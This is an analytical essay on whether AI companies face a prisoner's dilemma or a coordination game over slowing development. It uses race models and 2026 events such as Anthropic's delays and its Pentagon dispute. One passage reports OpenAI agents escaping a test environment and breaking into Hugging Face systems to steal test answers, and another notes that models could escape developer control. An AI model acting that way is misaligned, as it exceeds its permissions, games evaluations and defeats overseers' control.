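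In these cases, the car makers agreed on what each of them would do, so nobody did more. The Chicken of Tomorrow agreement set a minimum that everyone was free to exceed, and at least two chains quickly did. An authority can see this difference in the written agreement before approving it. It is harder to see whether firms have a private understanding that nobody will exceed the minimum.

Comparing the number of good and bad agreements would be misleading, because the known cases are not a representative sample. Cartels usually come to light because a customer complains or a member confesses to escape a fine, so the known ones are nearly all harmful. Few people would have had a reason to report competitors who secretly agreed to make their products cleaner and kept their prices down. The agreements that authorities have cleared are biased the other way, because companies tend to submit plans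 that their lawyers think are safe.

The cases people argue about were also selected. Unilever and the critics each chose a case that supported their own argument, the deodorants for Unilever and the car makers for the critics. The ACM chose to revisit a refusal that had turned out well for its reputation. It did not publish a similar study of an industry where it had refused an agreement and nothing improved. If a company dropped its plan before contacting the ACM, there would be no refusal to revisit.

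## Models of the AI race compared with the sustainability case

AI companies now make the first-mover argument about their own industry. They say each would accept slower or safer development if the others did, but none can do it alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July 2026 that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories said "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down by itself.

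Leaders of AI companies have also expressed support for a pause if their competitors paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join. He answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In June, Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It argued that a company pausing alone would only change who was in front.

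Hassabis's answer fits a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma equally well, because firms in both games prefer a joint pause to a joint race. The games differ in what a company would do once its rivals had paused. Anthropic's statement is more informative because in it Anthropic at least says what it expects to do.

### The first careful statement

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then affiliated with OpenAI, argue in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that competition can lead companies to skimp on responsible development. They use the term to mean testing systems, studying their social effects before release, and being willing to delay or abandon them, all of which takes time. A company that skimps gains ground on its rivals, which gives them a reason to skimp too. In the worst case, the companies cut safety until winning is barely worth anything.

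Economists call the benefit of being first with a new technology a first-mover *advantage*. An AI company's first-mover *disadvantage* is largely the fear of giving up that advantage by being the first to show restraint. Askell and colleagues acknowledged that the advantage may not exist. Late entrants can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some studies find that this often outweighs the benefit of being early. If so, AI companies have much less reason to race.

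They then asked when a company would cooperate. Suppose it thinks its rival will develop responsibly with probability *p*. It earns *a* if both are responsible, *b* if it is responsible alone, *c* if only its rival is responsible, and *d* if neither is. It should be responsible if

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b* > *pc* + (1 − *p*)*d*.

Five things make this more likely:

- more trust in the rival (a higher *p*);
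- more to gain from joint responsibility (a higher *a*);
- less to lose from being responsible alone (a higher *b*);
- less to gain from exploiting a responsible rival (a lower *c*);
- worse results when nobody is responsible (a lower *d*).

First-mover disadvantage is the gap between *d* and *b*, so it is only part of the problem. In the coordination game described earlier, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* were 12, 6, 11 and 10, a firm had to be more than 80% sure that its rival would also show restraint. If the firm lost 1 instead of 4 by going first, that threshold would fall to 50%. Reducing the loss from going first can therefore partly substitute for an agreement.

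Askell and colleagues argued that cooperation is harder between close rivals because each has more to gain by exploiting the other. They also noted that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would solve a "stag hunt", a kind of coordination game, but the reverse is not true.

### How a race lowers safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, had earlier put the race into a simple mathematical model:

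1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so precautions hold a team back.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.
5. If the AI works, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much a team minds losing.

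The losers' precautions make no difference to the danger, because the winner's safety level sets the risk for everyone.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Teams stop cutting when *se*/µ equals 1/*n*, so

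*s* = µ/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. With two teams, and µ and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If two teams mind losing only half as much, they take every precaution and the risk disappears.

In the first example, each team has a 50% chance of winning and the winner's AI has a 50% chance of working, so each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both teams took every precaution, each would expect 0.50. A team that took them alone would win only one time in eight and expect 0.125. The teams therefore face a first-mover disadvantage, but they also have a motive to agree to take precautions together.

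Whether the teams would keep the agreement depends on how finely they can adjust their safety. If they could choose only between 0.5 and 1, a team with a fully safe rival would earn 0.50 by staying fully safe and 0.44 by dropping to 0.5, so the agreement would hold once both had joined. But if they can choose any level, the team does best by cutting its safety to about 0.82, which earns it 0.54, and its rival then has a reason to cut too. The main threat to the agreement is therefore a small cut that others may not notice, rather than open defection.

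Knowing more about capabilities makes this race more dangerous. If each team knows its own capability, or both teams' capabilities, the chance of disaster in the two-team example rises from 50% to 67%. This result does not show that companies should avoid monitoring one another, because the teams in the model choose their level of safety only once and cannot react to what a rival does.

### Models from 2026

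Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separated two reasons why companies go too fast. One is the contest for commercial leadership. The other is that each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates, even though a catastrophe at any company would destroy them all. Slower research gives safety research more time. A company will accept another month of delay only if the delay cuts the total hazard by at least

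*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *N* is the number of companies, *r* is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves a company's odds of winning the commercial prize, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies and Gan's values for the other parameters, the threshold is about 8.3% a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest. If a rule bound all three companies, the threshold would be only *r*, or 0.25% a month.

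The scenario covers the period from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this takes 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, it takes 69 months and the chance is about 6%. If only one company slows to the common rule's pace, the chance in this model falls to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction achieved under the common rule, and it occurs partly because the other two companies also slow down somewhat.

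Gan took the assumed 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is 25% instead, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

The companies in Gan's model choose their pace once, whereas those in *Racing to Ruin* can see a rival stop and respond. Suppose another month of development would raise all of a company's future profits by 2%, with a 1% chance of ending them for good. The company carries on even if its rival has stopped. If the chance of disaster is 3%, the company prefers to stop if its rival has stopped. But it may not want to stop if its rival keeps going, because the rival's work exposes both of them to the disaster anyway. Fudenberg and Koh therefore found a competitive problem when the risk is low and a coordination problem when it is high.

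If companies see each other's decisions immediately, the coordination problem disappears, because a company that stops knows its rival will see this and stop too. If detection is too slow, both may race until disaster. When trust is so low that each company thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can do harm, because it tempts each company to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

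*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can pause and restart while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Low risk again leads to racing, and high risk rules out a permanent race. In between, racing and pacing are both stable. In one example from this middle range, a leader whose rival always races earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and 0.3448 if it races. It therefore races, even though going first would reduce its earnings by only about 1.5%.

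There is little evidence on how people behave in such races. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and they took risks when they fell behind. The data did not support the expected difference between higher and lower levels of risk, which is a problem for models in which danger makes companies careful. But according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), which reproduces the rules, unsafe choices endangered only the earnings of the company that made them. The experiment therefore did not test whether people hold back when a catastrophe would affect everyone in the race.

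### The two cases side by side

| | Costlier sustainable production | Safer or slower AI development |
|---|---|---|
| What the pioneer loses | Sales or margin on a product | Sales, and perhaps its place at the frontier |
| Whether it can recover | Often, by bringing back the cheap product | Probably after a short delay, less clearly after a long pause |
| Who suffers the harm | Mostly people outside the sale | Outsiders in everyday misuse, everyone in a catastrophe |
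| Whether buyers can see the difference | Yes, with a trusted label | Partly for reliability, hardly at all for catastrophic risk |
| Whether the effort helps rivals | Usually not much | Yes, if it yields safety findings or prevents a shared disaster |
| What the practice does | Makes a product dearer | Adds cost, or withholds the product |
| What outsiders can do | Undercut, and undo part of the benefit | Undo most of the benefit if they reach the same capability |

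**The loss** from moving first could be much larger in AI. Lidl could put its cheaper bananas back on the shelves. An AI company can restart its research, but by then its rivals may have taken the scarce chips and researchers, and its customers may not want to switch back. Under Gan's formula, a company level with two rivals has a 33% chance of commercial leadership, and falling a year behind them cuts that to about 17%, a heavy but not fatal loss. This estimate is weak evidence because Gan chose the strength of the contest to make the model produce an assumed racing speed.

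The biggest difference in favour of cooperation is who suffers the harm. An AI company that believes going too fast could destroy it along with everyone else has a selfish reason to want restraint. Poultry farmers lack that reason because they do not expect cramped conditions for chickens to destroy their industry. Cooperation to prevent a catastrophe is also easier to justify as fair to buyers, since they would be among the victims, whereas cotton buyers in Europe gain little from cleaner water near the fields.

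This does not apply to every harm from AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of fake intimate images. Their victims are neither the company nor its customer, so the harm is an ordinary externality, like pollution.

**Buyers** are less help in AI. Dutch shoppers could rely on a star label because inspectors can count chickens per square metre, but even developers find it hard to measure how dangerous an AI model is. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) observes that customers struggle to evaluate AI safety and may prefer better performance. It adds that drug makers rarely race to the bottom on safety, despite intense competition, because regulators demand extensive tests and companies pay for failures. The comparison suggests that regulation and liability can protect safety without an agreement between competitors.

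The spillover argument for cooperation is more convincing in AI than in sustainability. Schinkel struggled to think of a sustainability investment that cost its maker more than it earned while rivals benefited for free. Research into making powerful models safer fits that description fairly well if the company that does it publishes the method. In Schinkel and Spiegel's model, companies invest more when they coordinate their investment than when they compete if the spillover is more than half the degree of substitution between their products. A method that helped a rival as much as its discoverer would always meet that condition. The model covers improvements that customers pay for, so it applies here only by analogy, but it suggests that cooperation is most likely to help in safety research.

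**Withholding the product** makes an agreement between AI companies harder to justify. Shoppers under the Chicken of Tomorrow agreement would still have had chicken, but customers of AI companies that slow their research have to wait for a better model, which might have cured a disease or written better software. Gan noted that pacing could free computing power to serve customers with existing models, but the analysis does not show that they would be better off overall.

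### Four kinds of restraint

"Cooperation on AI safety" covers very different practices. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) lists, among others, joint testing, reporting incidents to one another, exchanging safety methods, pooling computing power, setting standards and pausing development. The case for an agreement is strong for some of these and weak for others.

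#### Testing and safeguards

Safeguards on AI models are the closest to sustainable production, because they add cost while the product stays on sale. A business that uses AI to handle its accounts wants a model that works reliably and resists hackers, so a company may profit by being the first to add such protections, in which case there is no first-mover disadvantage to correct. But customers gain little from safeguards against misuse that hurts strangers, and may dislike the refusals, so the companies are either in a prisoner's dilemma or have no motive to agree at all.

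Sales data could help to show whether a company was right to fear adding a safeguard before its rivals. The fear was justified if customers leave when the company adds the safeguard and come back when rivals add it too. It was not justified if rivals copy the safeguard without an agreement. The company's attitude to a law requiring the safeguard would help to show whether it wants all companies to make the change together.

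An agreement that covers only safety work could also lead companies to compete harder on capabilities. Gan calculated what would happen if every company had to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 54%, a large improvement, but it would have fallen further if the companies had not also shifted computing power from customers to capability research.

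#### Sharing safety findings

Safety research resembles the shared advertising campaign in the earlier example, which cost more than one firm would gain but less than two would gain together. Once a company has a finding, publishing it may cost little, and the company benefits if it helps rivals avoid an accident. The difficulty is paying for the research. Joint funding could solve that without restricting what anyone sells.

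Some safety findings also make models more capable, and publishing those gives away a lead. Companies would then hold them back, or share them only with rivals that share theirs in return. Researchers could usefully study which findings companies publish without getting anything in return, and whether rivals use them.

Gan found that publishing *capability* findings could in theory slow the race to the pace it would have under a common rule, because no company could get ahead. But companies would have to publish everything at once, and foreign developers would get the findings too.

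#### Delaying a release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a company that delays a finished model for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors. But rivals can see a release, and a delay of a few weeks does not stop the company's research. An agreement to delay releases is therefore easier to monitor than an agreement on research, and a broken promise is less harmful to the companies that kept theirs. If companies expect to make many such decisions, the threat that competitors will return to hasty releases could keep each of them to the agreement. This is probably a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and a mild one if customers switch back easily. Data on how many customers a company loses during a delay, and how many it regains, would help show how mild it is.

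Delaying a model's release does little to reduce dangers that arise inside the company. A model can help build its successor, or escape its developers' control, before any customer has used it. Fudenberg and Koh show that hidden internal models also make pacing harder to sustain, because a company can build a lead before anyone notices. They suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the time a lead goes unnoticed.

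#### Slowing capability research

The dispute over which game describes the AI race matters most here, because a company that slows its research risks its place at the frontier. The argument for a coordination game is that nobody wants to win a race that ends in catastrophe. On this view, even selfish companies would stop if they believed that the danger was high and that others would stop too, and if they could check. An agreement would then serve mostly to assure each company that the others will stop, and it would be fairly easy to keep.

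Gan's calculation is the best argument that sharing a catastrophe is not enough to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. Each of three companies counts only a third of the danger it adds but keeps all of the commercial benefit of arriving sooner, so each would gain by speeding up again if all three slowed to the pace set by the common rule.

The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, since companies that can watch and respond to one another can sometimes sustain restraint that companies choosing only once could not. But even in the models that allow this, the companies must believe the risk is high enough. A company that puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% will race in conditions where one that puts it at 30% would stop. Most of these models treat the companies as alike, so they leave out such disagreement. They also leave out a problem Felstead raises, that each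 company may believe it is more careful than its competitors. Such a company could sincerely fear a catastrophe and conclude that it should stay ahead.

On present evidence, slowing research looks more like a prisoner's dilemma than the public statements imply, mainly because companies cannot easily see each other's internal work. Three things could change that assessment: companies' risk estimates written for internal use rather than for lobbying, a reliable way to detect a secret training run within weeks, and a company that stays paused after its rivals have paused, when it could have overtaken them. If companies supported a binding limit on their own research, that would also be evidence that they want a joint slowdown, but not that they would keep to one voluntarily.

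### Developers outside the agreement

US companies and policymakers fear that slowing down would let China take the lead, where developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are catching up. A sustainability agreement also leaves some companies out, but they usually do limited damage. If foreign producers supply 5% of a country's chicken, the agreement still gives the other 95% of the birds more space. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, by contrast, one careless team can determine the risk for everyone by winning the race. Anthropic warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up, and said a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries.

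The objection is weaker for a short pause than for a long one. If outsiders are six months behind, companies at the frontier can pause for about that long before anyone overtakes them. They may have longer, since followers learn partly by copying leaders and would have less to copy. The objection is also weaker for agreements on safeguards and safety findings, because these need not reduce the participants' lead much. But outsiders who release an unprotected model can still undo the benefit of safeguards against misuse.

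Much also depends on whether the outsiders want to race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) acknowledges that the usual case for racing describes a prisoner's dilemma, but disputes that racing is in a country's interest. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the rewards of winning and overlook that racing makes the opponent more likely to race.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) represents the winner's advantage as a variable, *W*. A player gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* for losing safely. A player who races has a safety level of 0.85 instead of 1. If we read that level as the chance of avoiding disaster, and *W* is 0.1, a safe loser gets 0.90, while a player certain to win by racing can expect only 0.85. Self-interest would then favour a moratorium. If *W* is 0.8, the safe loser gets only 0.20, and the case for racing is much stronger.

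Governments may well believe that *W* is large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. American companies cannot change how the Chinese government weighs those risks by agreeing among themselves, but they could make it easier for the American and Chinese governments to negotiate by showing that developers can verify a pause.

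## What AI companies have done alone and together

Anthropic's actions in 2026 show that an AI company can hold back alone. It refused demands from the American military, kept a powerful model off the general market, let outside evaluators into the company and postponed the training of its next model, all without waiting for its rivals. But companies may hold back alone only when they lose little by it, and may stop short of what they themselves think is safe. Testing this requires knowing what companies lost by taking each step, and they have published little about that.

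### Postponing the next model

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, so the move delayed development and not just sales. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. Amodei said that no accident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

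Amodei called losing six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). Gan's model of the race suggests a smaller effect. For a company level with two rivals, losing six weeks would cut the chance of commercial leadership from 33% to roughly 31%. Anthropic will probably lose less than six weeks, because it continued smaller research projects that Amodei expects to make up part of the time. It also kept selling its current models.

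*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, which suggests that shareholders did not expect customers to leave for faster rivals. But in the same essay Amodei also asked Congress to slow those rivals down, and over the weekend rumours had spread that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. The shares had also been trading for less than two weeks. One morning's price is weak evidence, though it does count against the idea that investors always punish the company that goes first.

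At the same time, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better classifiers, the programs that detect attempts at misuse. This delayed some launches. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others.

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research into more capable models. Amodei wants a law requiring the whole industry to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. The gap between those figures is some of the best evidence for a first-mover disadvantage in AI, because it suggests how much longer Anthropic would wait if its rivals had to wait too. The gap may overstate the disadvantage, since Amodei described the 14-day wait as an experiment that could be lengthened. Either way, the figures are more consistent with a company doing too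 little on its own than with one doing nothing.

### Keeping Claude Mythos off the market

On 7 April, Anthropic revealed that its Claude Mythos model could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, as Axios reported. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations, giving them a preview version so that they could repair their software. About nine weeks later, on 9 June, it launched a model of the same class for general use, Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

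Anthropic does not seem to have published an estimate of the sales it gave up. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) judged the model to be about seven months ahead of trend in its ability to exploit flaws. A company with such a lead can wait nine weeks without much risk of being overtaken, at least in that skill. Anthropic also had a selfish reason to wait, since customers and governments would have blamed it if criminals had used the model for a wave of attacks.

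The American government's interventions soon made voluntary restraint harder to detect, because a company that expects the government to intervene anyway gives up less than it appears to when it holds back a model. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic had to suspend Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and restrict access to parts of it.

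These forced delays could be more informative than the voluntary ones. A company can choose to hold back a model when doing so would lose little revenue, but Anthropic did not choose when to suspend Fable 5. Its weekly sales from that period would show how many business customers left when the model was suspended and how many returned when it was restored. The restrictions on OpenAI would make those figures harder to interpret, because some of those customers may have had no better model to switch to.

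### What refusing the Pentagon cost

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War. The company signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). It would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

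Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute using the court's opinion. On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, told Amodei to accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March, and on 6 March the department ordered its removal within 180 days. Fortune (2026) reported that defence contractors also had to certify that they did not use Anthropic's models in their Pentagon work.

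Anthropic's executives told a court what they expected to lose. The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales* lists more than $150 million a year from existing and expected contracts with the department, and between half and all of the revenue from defence contractors and others who depend on it. Some private customers became nervous too. According to Allmind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions*, the executives cited:

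- a $15 million deal that the customer paused;
- a $10 million deal that the customer cut by half;
- two financial firms that would not complete deals worth $80 million together unless they could cancel at will.

The executives were trying to convince a court that the harm was serious, so they had a reason to give high estimates. Amodei had earlier said that the law was too narrow to affect business unrelated to Pentagon contracts, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud*. The blog essay *Two Anthropics* puts the company's annualised revenue at roughly $10 billion, so the $150 million would be about 1.5% of it. The eventual loss could be much larger, because Anthropic's public-sector business grew fourfold between December and January, and the company had expected it to bring in several billion dollars within five years.

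JURIST's *Anthropic sues US Defense Department over ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports that OpenAI struck its own deal to supply the department after the dispute began. This is the closest example in AI of the first-mover disadvantage companies describe, because one firm accepted a loss on principle and a competitor took the business. It also fits the replacement excuse, since the military still got an AI supplier. Whether Anthropic prevented either of the two uses depends on what OpenAI's deal allows.

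However, most of the loss came from a government punishing a supplier rather than from customers preferring a cheaper or faster product. If every AI company had refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have had no other supplier, and its threat would have been weaker. So the companies might have benefited from an agreement, but they would have needed permission from the government they were refusing.

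Courts have upheld part of the punishment. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the two designations unlawful, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Neither the dispute nor the forced suspension of its models crippled the company. In November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). It might have raised even more without the dispute, so the offering does not show that the refusal brought in as much money as it lost.

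### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

OpenAI's clearest act of restraint followed an accident. In July it disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to a test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach forced the company to pause model training. OpenAI also shut down and encrypted a research model involved in the break-in, a prototype it had never planned to sell. It has not said how much the pause cost.

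A company that has just lost control of its agents has good reasons to pause regardless of what its rivals do, so this pause is weak evidence of restraint in ordinary times. In September Altman also said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time. Delaying the share sale may have spared OpenAI some shareholder pressure, but it did not slow any research.

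There is less evidence about Google DeepMind and Microsoft. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models in early 2026. In September, Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported Amodei's call for a slowdown. Neither Google DeepMind nor Microsoft appears to have announced a delay like Anthropic's. The day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement, in which AI models help to build their successors, for the latest advance in its Gemini models. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to slow that practice.

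Nearly all the evidence that AI companies can hold back alone comes from one company. In the Dutch chicken market, Jumbo followed Albert Heijn's first step with a stricter one within five months. No other AI company has yet matched Anthropic's delay, but its rivals have had only a few days to respond.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

The companies' written policies better support the claim that restraint depends on competitors. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards required for its most dangerous models, and allows the company to relax them if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce it publicly.

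Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it published the third version of its scaling policy, the document that ties its safeguards to its models' abilities. Earlier versions contained a commitment that could have stopped a release. According to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, the company replaced that commitment with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that it publishes and grades itself on. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

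Kaplan also argued that one company's pause would not make the world safer while the others raced ahead. This is mainly the replacement excuse, and OpenAI's clause relies on similar reasoning, since its test is whether a change would add to the total risk. Neither company had to claim that safeguards would drive customers away. A company that thinks its own restraint is useless will want nearly every capable developer to join an agreement, while one that fears losing sales may be content if its closest competitors do.

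Anthropic had not fallen behind either when it dropped the commitment. Its sales were surging at the start of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. Nine months later it postponed pretraining without waiting for its rivals to do the same. The company still exercised restraint after giving up the promise, but it was free to decide each time whether doing so was worthwhile.

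People also cite an open letter from March 2023 as evidence of deadlock. In it, the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced technology, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, but no leading laboratory paused.

Competition is only one possible explanation for the letter's failure. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He gave this explanation three years later, when it suited his argument. If he held that view in 2023, Anthropic would have rejected even a pause that bound everybody, and the companies were closer to having no motive to agree than to a prisoner's dilemma. Either way, the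 letter asked every laboratory to stop together, so its failure is not evidence of what would have happened to one that stopped first.

### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that a responsible company can gain by going first. He calls this a "race to the top", and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains how it is supposed to work:

1. A company adopts a responsible practice.
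2. Some skilled people choose to work there because of it.
3. They tell the companies they turned down why they did so.
4. Those companies adopt the practice to avoid losing more recruits.

Amodei says he asks new employees to deliver this message, and that rivals "almost without fail" become more interested once a few have done so. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He thinks this force is strong enough to counteract the pressure that competition can also put on companies to be less safe.

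The argument contradicts first-mover disadvantage because it implies that the pioneer gains staff and reputation, and that its rivals are worse off until they follow. In the payoff tables, a firm that goes clean alone would earn more than 6, and its dirty rival would earn less than before. The Dutch supermarkets' response to campaigners' praise and blame is a reason to take the argument seriously. A few hundred researchers who can choose their employer might have more influence over an AI company than shoppers have over a supermarket.

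The main evidence is Amodei's own account, which gives few details and refers to the admired practice only as "X". Anthropic could make the claim much easier to check by naming the practices that recruits mentioned and saying when rivals adopted them.

The best public example is the scaling policy. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published their own by May 2024. Imitation may explain this, but so may the British government's request that AI companies set out their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. As we have seen, both Anthropic and OpenAI later loosened the part of their policies that could disadvantage them most. Competition for recruits may lead companies to publish similar policies, but it may not be enough to make them keep to those policies when a release is at stake.

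More recently, in September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving a team of outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access so that they could check its training methods and report incidents. They had begun work by the end of November. Amodei regards this access as the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and the race models support this view. The commitment means Anthropic gives up some secrecy but probably loses few sales, so it is a mild test of first-mover disadvantage.

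In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that these evaluators will restrain anyone. He points out that supervisors can sit inside banks because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators who enter by invitation, he argues, will either depend on the industry for their pay or earn a fraction of what the staff around them earn and then apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. His objection applies less to some of Amodei's proposals, because Amodei also asked governments to make evaluators compulsory, and in November called for mandatory testing by public agencies or organisations they license. But until such a law exists, Anthropic can end the arrangement when it likes.

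Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top has another weakness. It works best for the leading company, so a company that believes in it has a reason to stay ahead, which speeds up the whole field. Several prominent safety researchers have broken with Anthropic, and some argue that it has brought the industry closer to AI that improves itself. In November a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI laboratory, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside Anthropic's offices on the day its shares began trading. Such criticism may help explain why Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks later. If the people who care most about safety stop admiring the company, it will find it harder to attract them by being responsible.

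### What the companies did together

The joint steps of 2026 have mostly been promises to prepare for restraint. In the July letter "Pacing the Frontier", AI workers asked for an international framework and for the American government to support the development of technical and political tools that would make a slowdown possible. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories, told Fortune that they wanted the option of a pause but not a pause itself.

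Like a bare announcement in the coordination game, a signature costs a company nothing, so it gives rivals little assurance.

The September endorsements have the same problem. Amodei's first essay called for slower progress, and Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Nadella supported it within hours, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, understandably, since a slower race could mean fewer orders for chips. The other four's support is better evidence that they wanted to seem willing to slow down than that they would have done so. Amodei wrote that some useful kinds of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government help, and this has since become a separate dispute about antitrust law.

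On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should set up:

- internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave;
- an internal team that checks those controls;
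- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- a committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord has no legal force, although Trump called it "morally binding". Like a sustainability agreement that sets a minimum standard, it lets any signatory do more. But it doesn't limit how fast the companies develop their models, which is probably why Huang could sign it after opposing Amodei's plan.

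The accord's backers also disagree about what it is for. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety, while Amodei called it only "a start". The companies may have hoped to head off a stricter law, but Trump has resisted new rules for AI, so at the time they had little to fear from the federal government and little reason to promise anything expensive.

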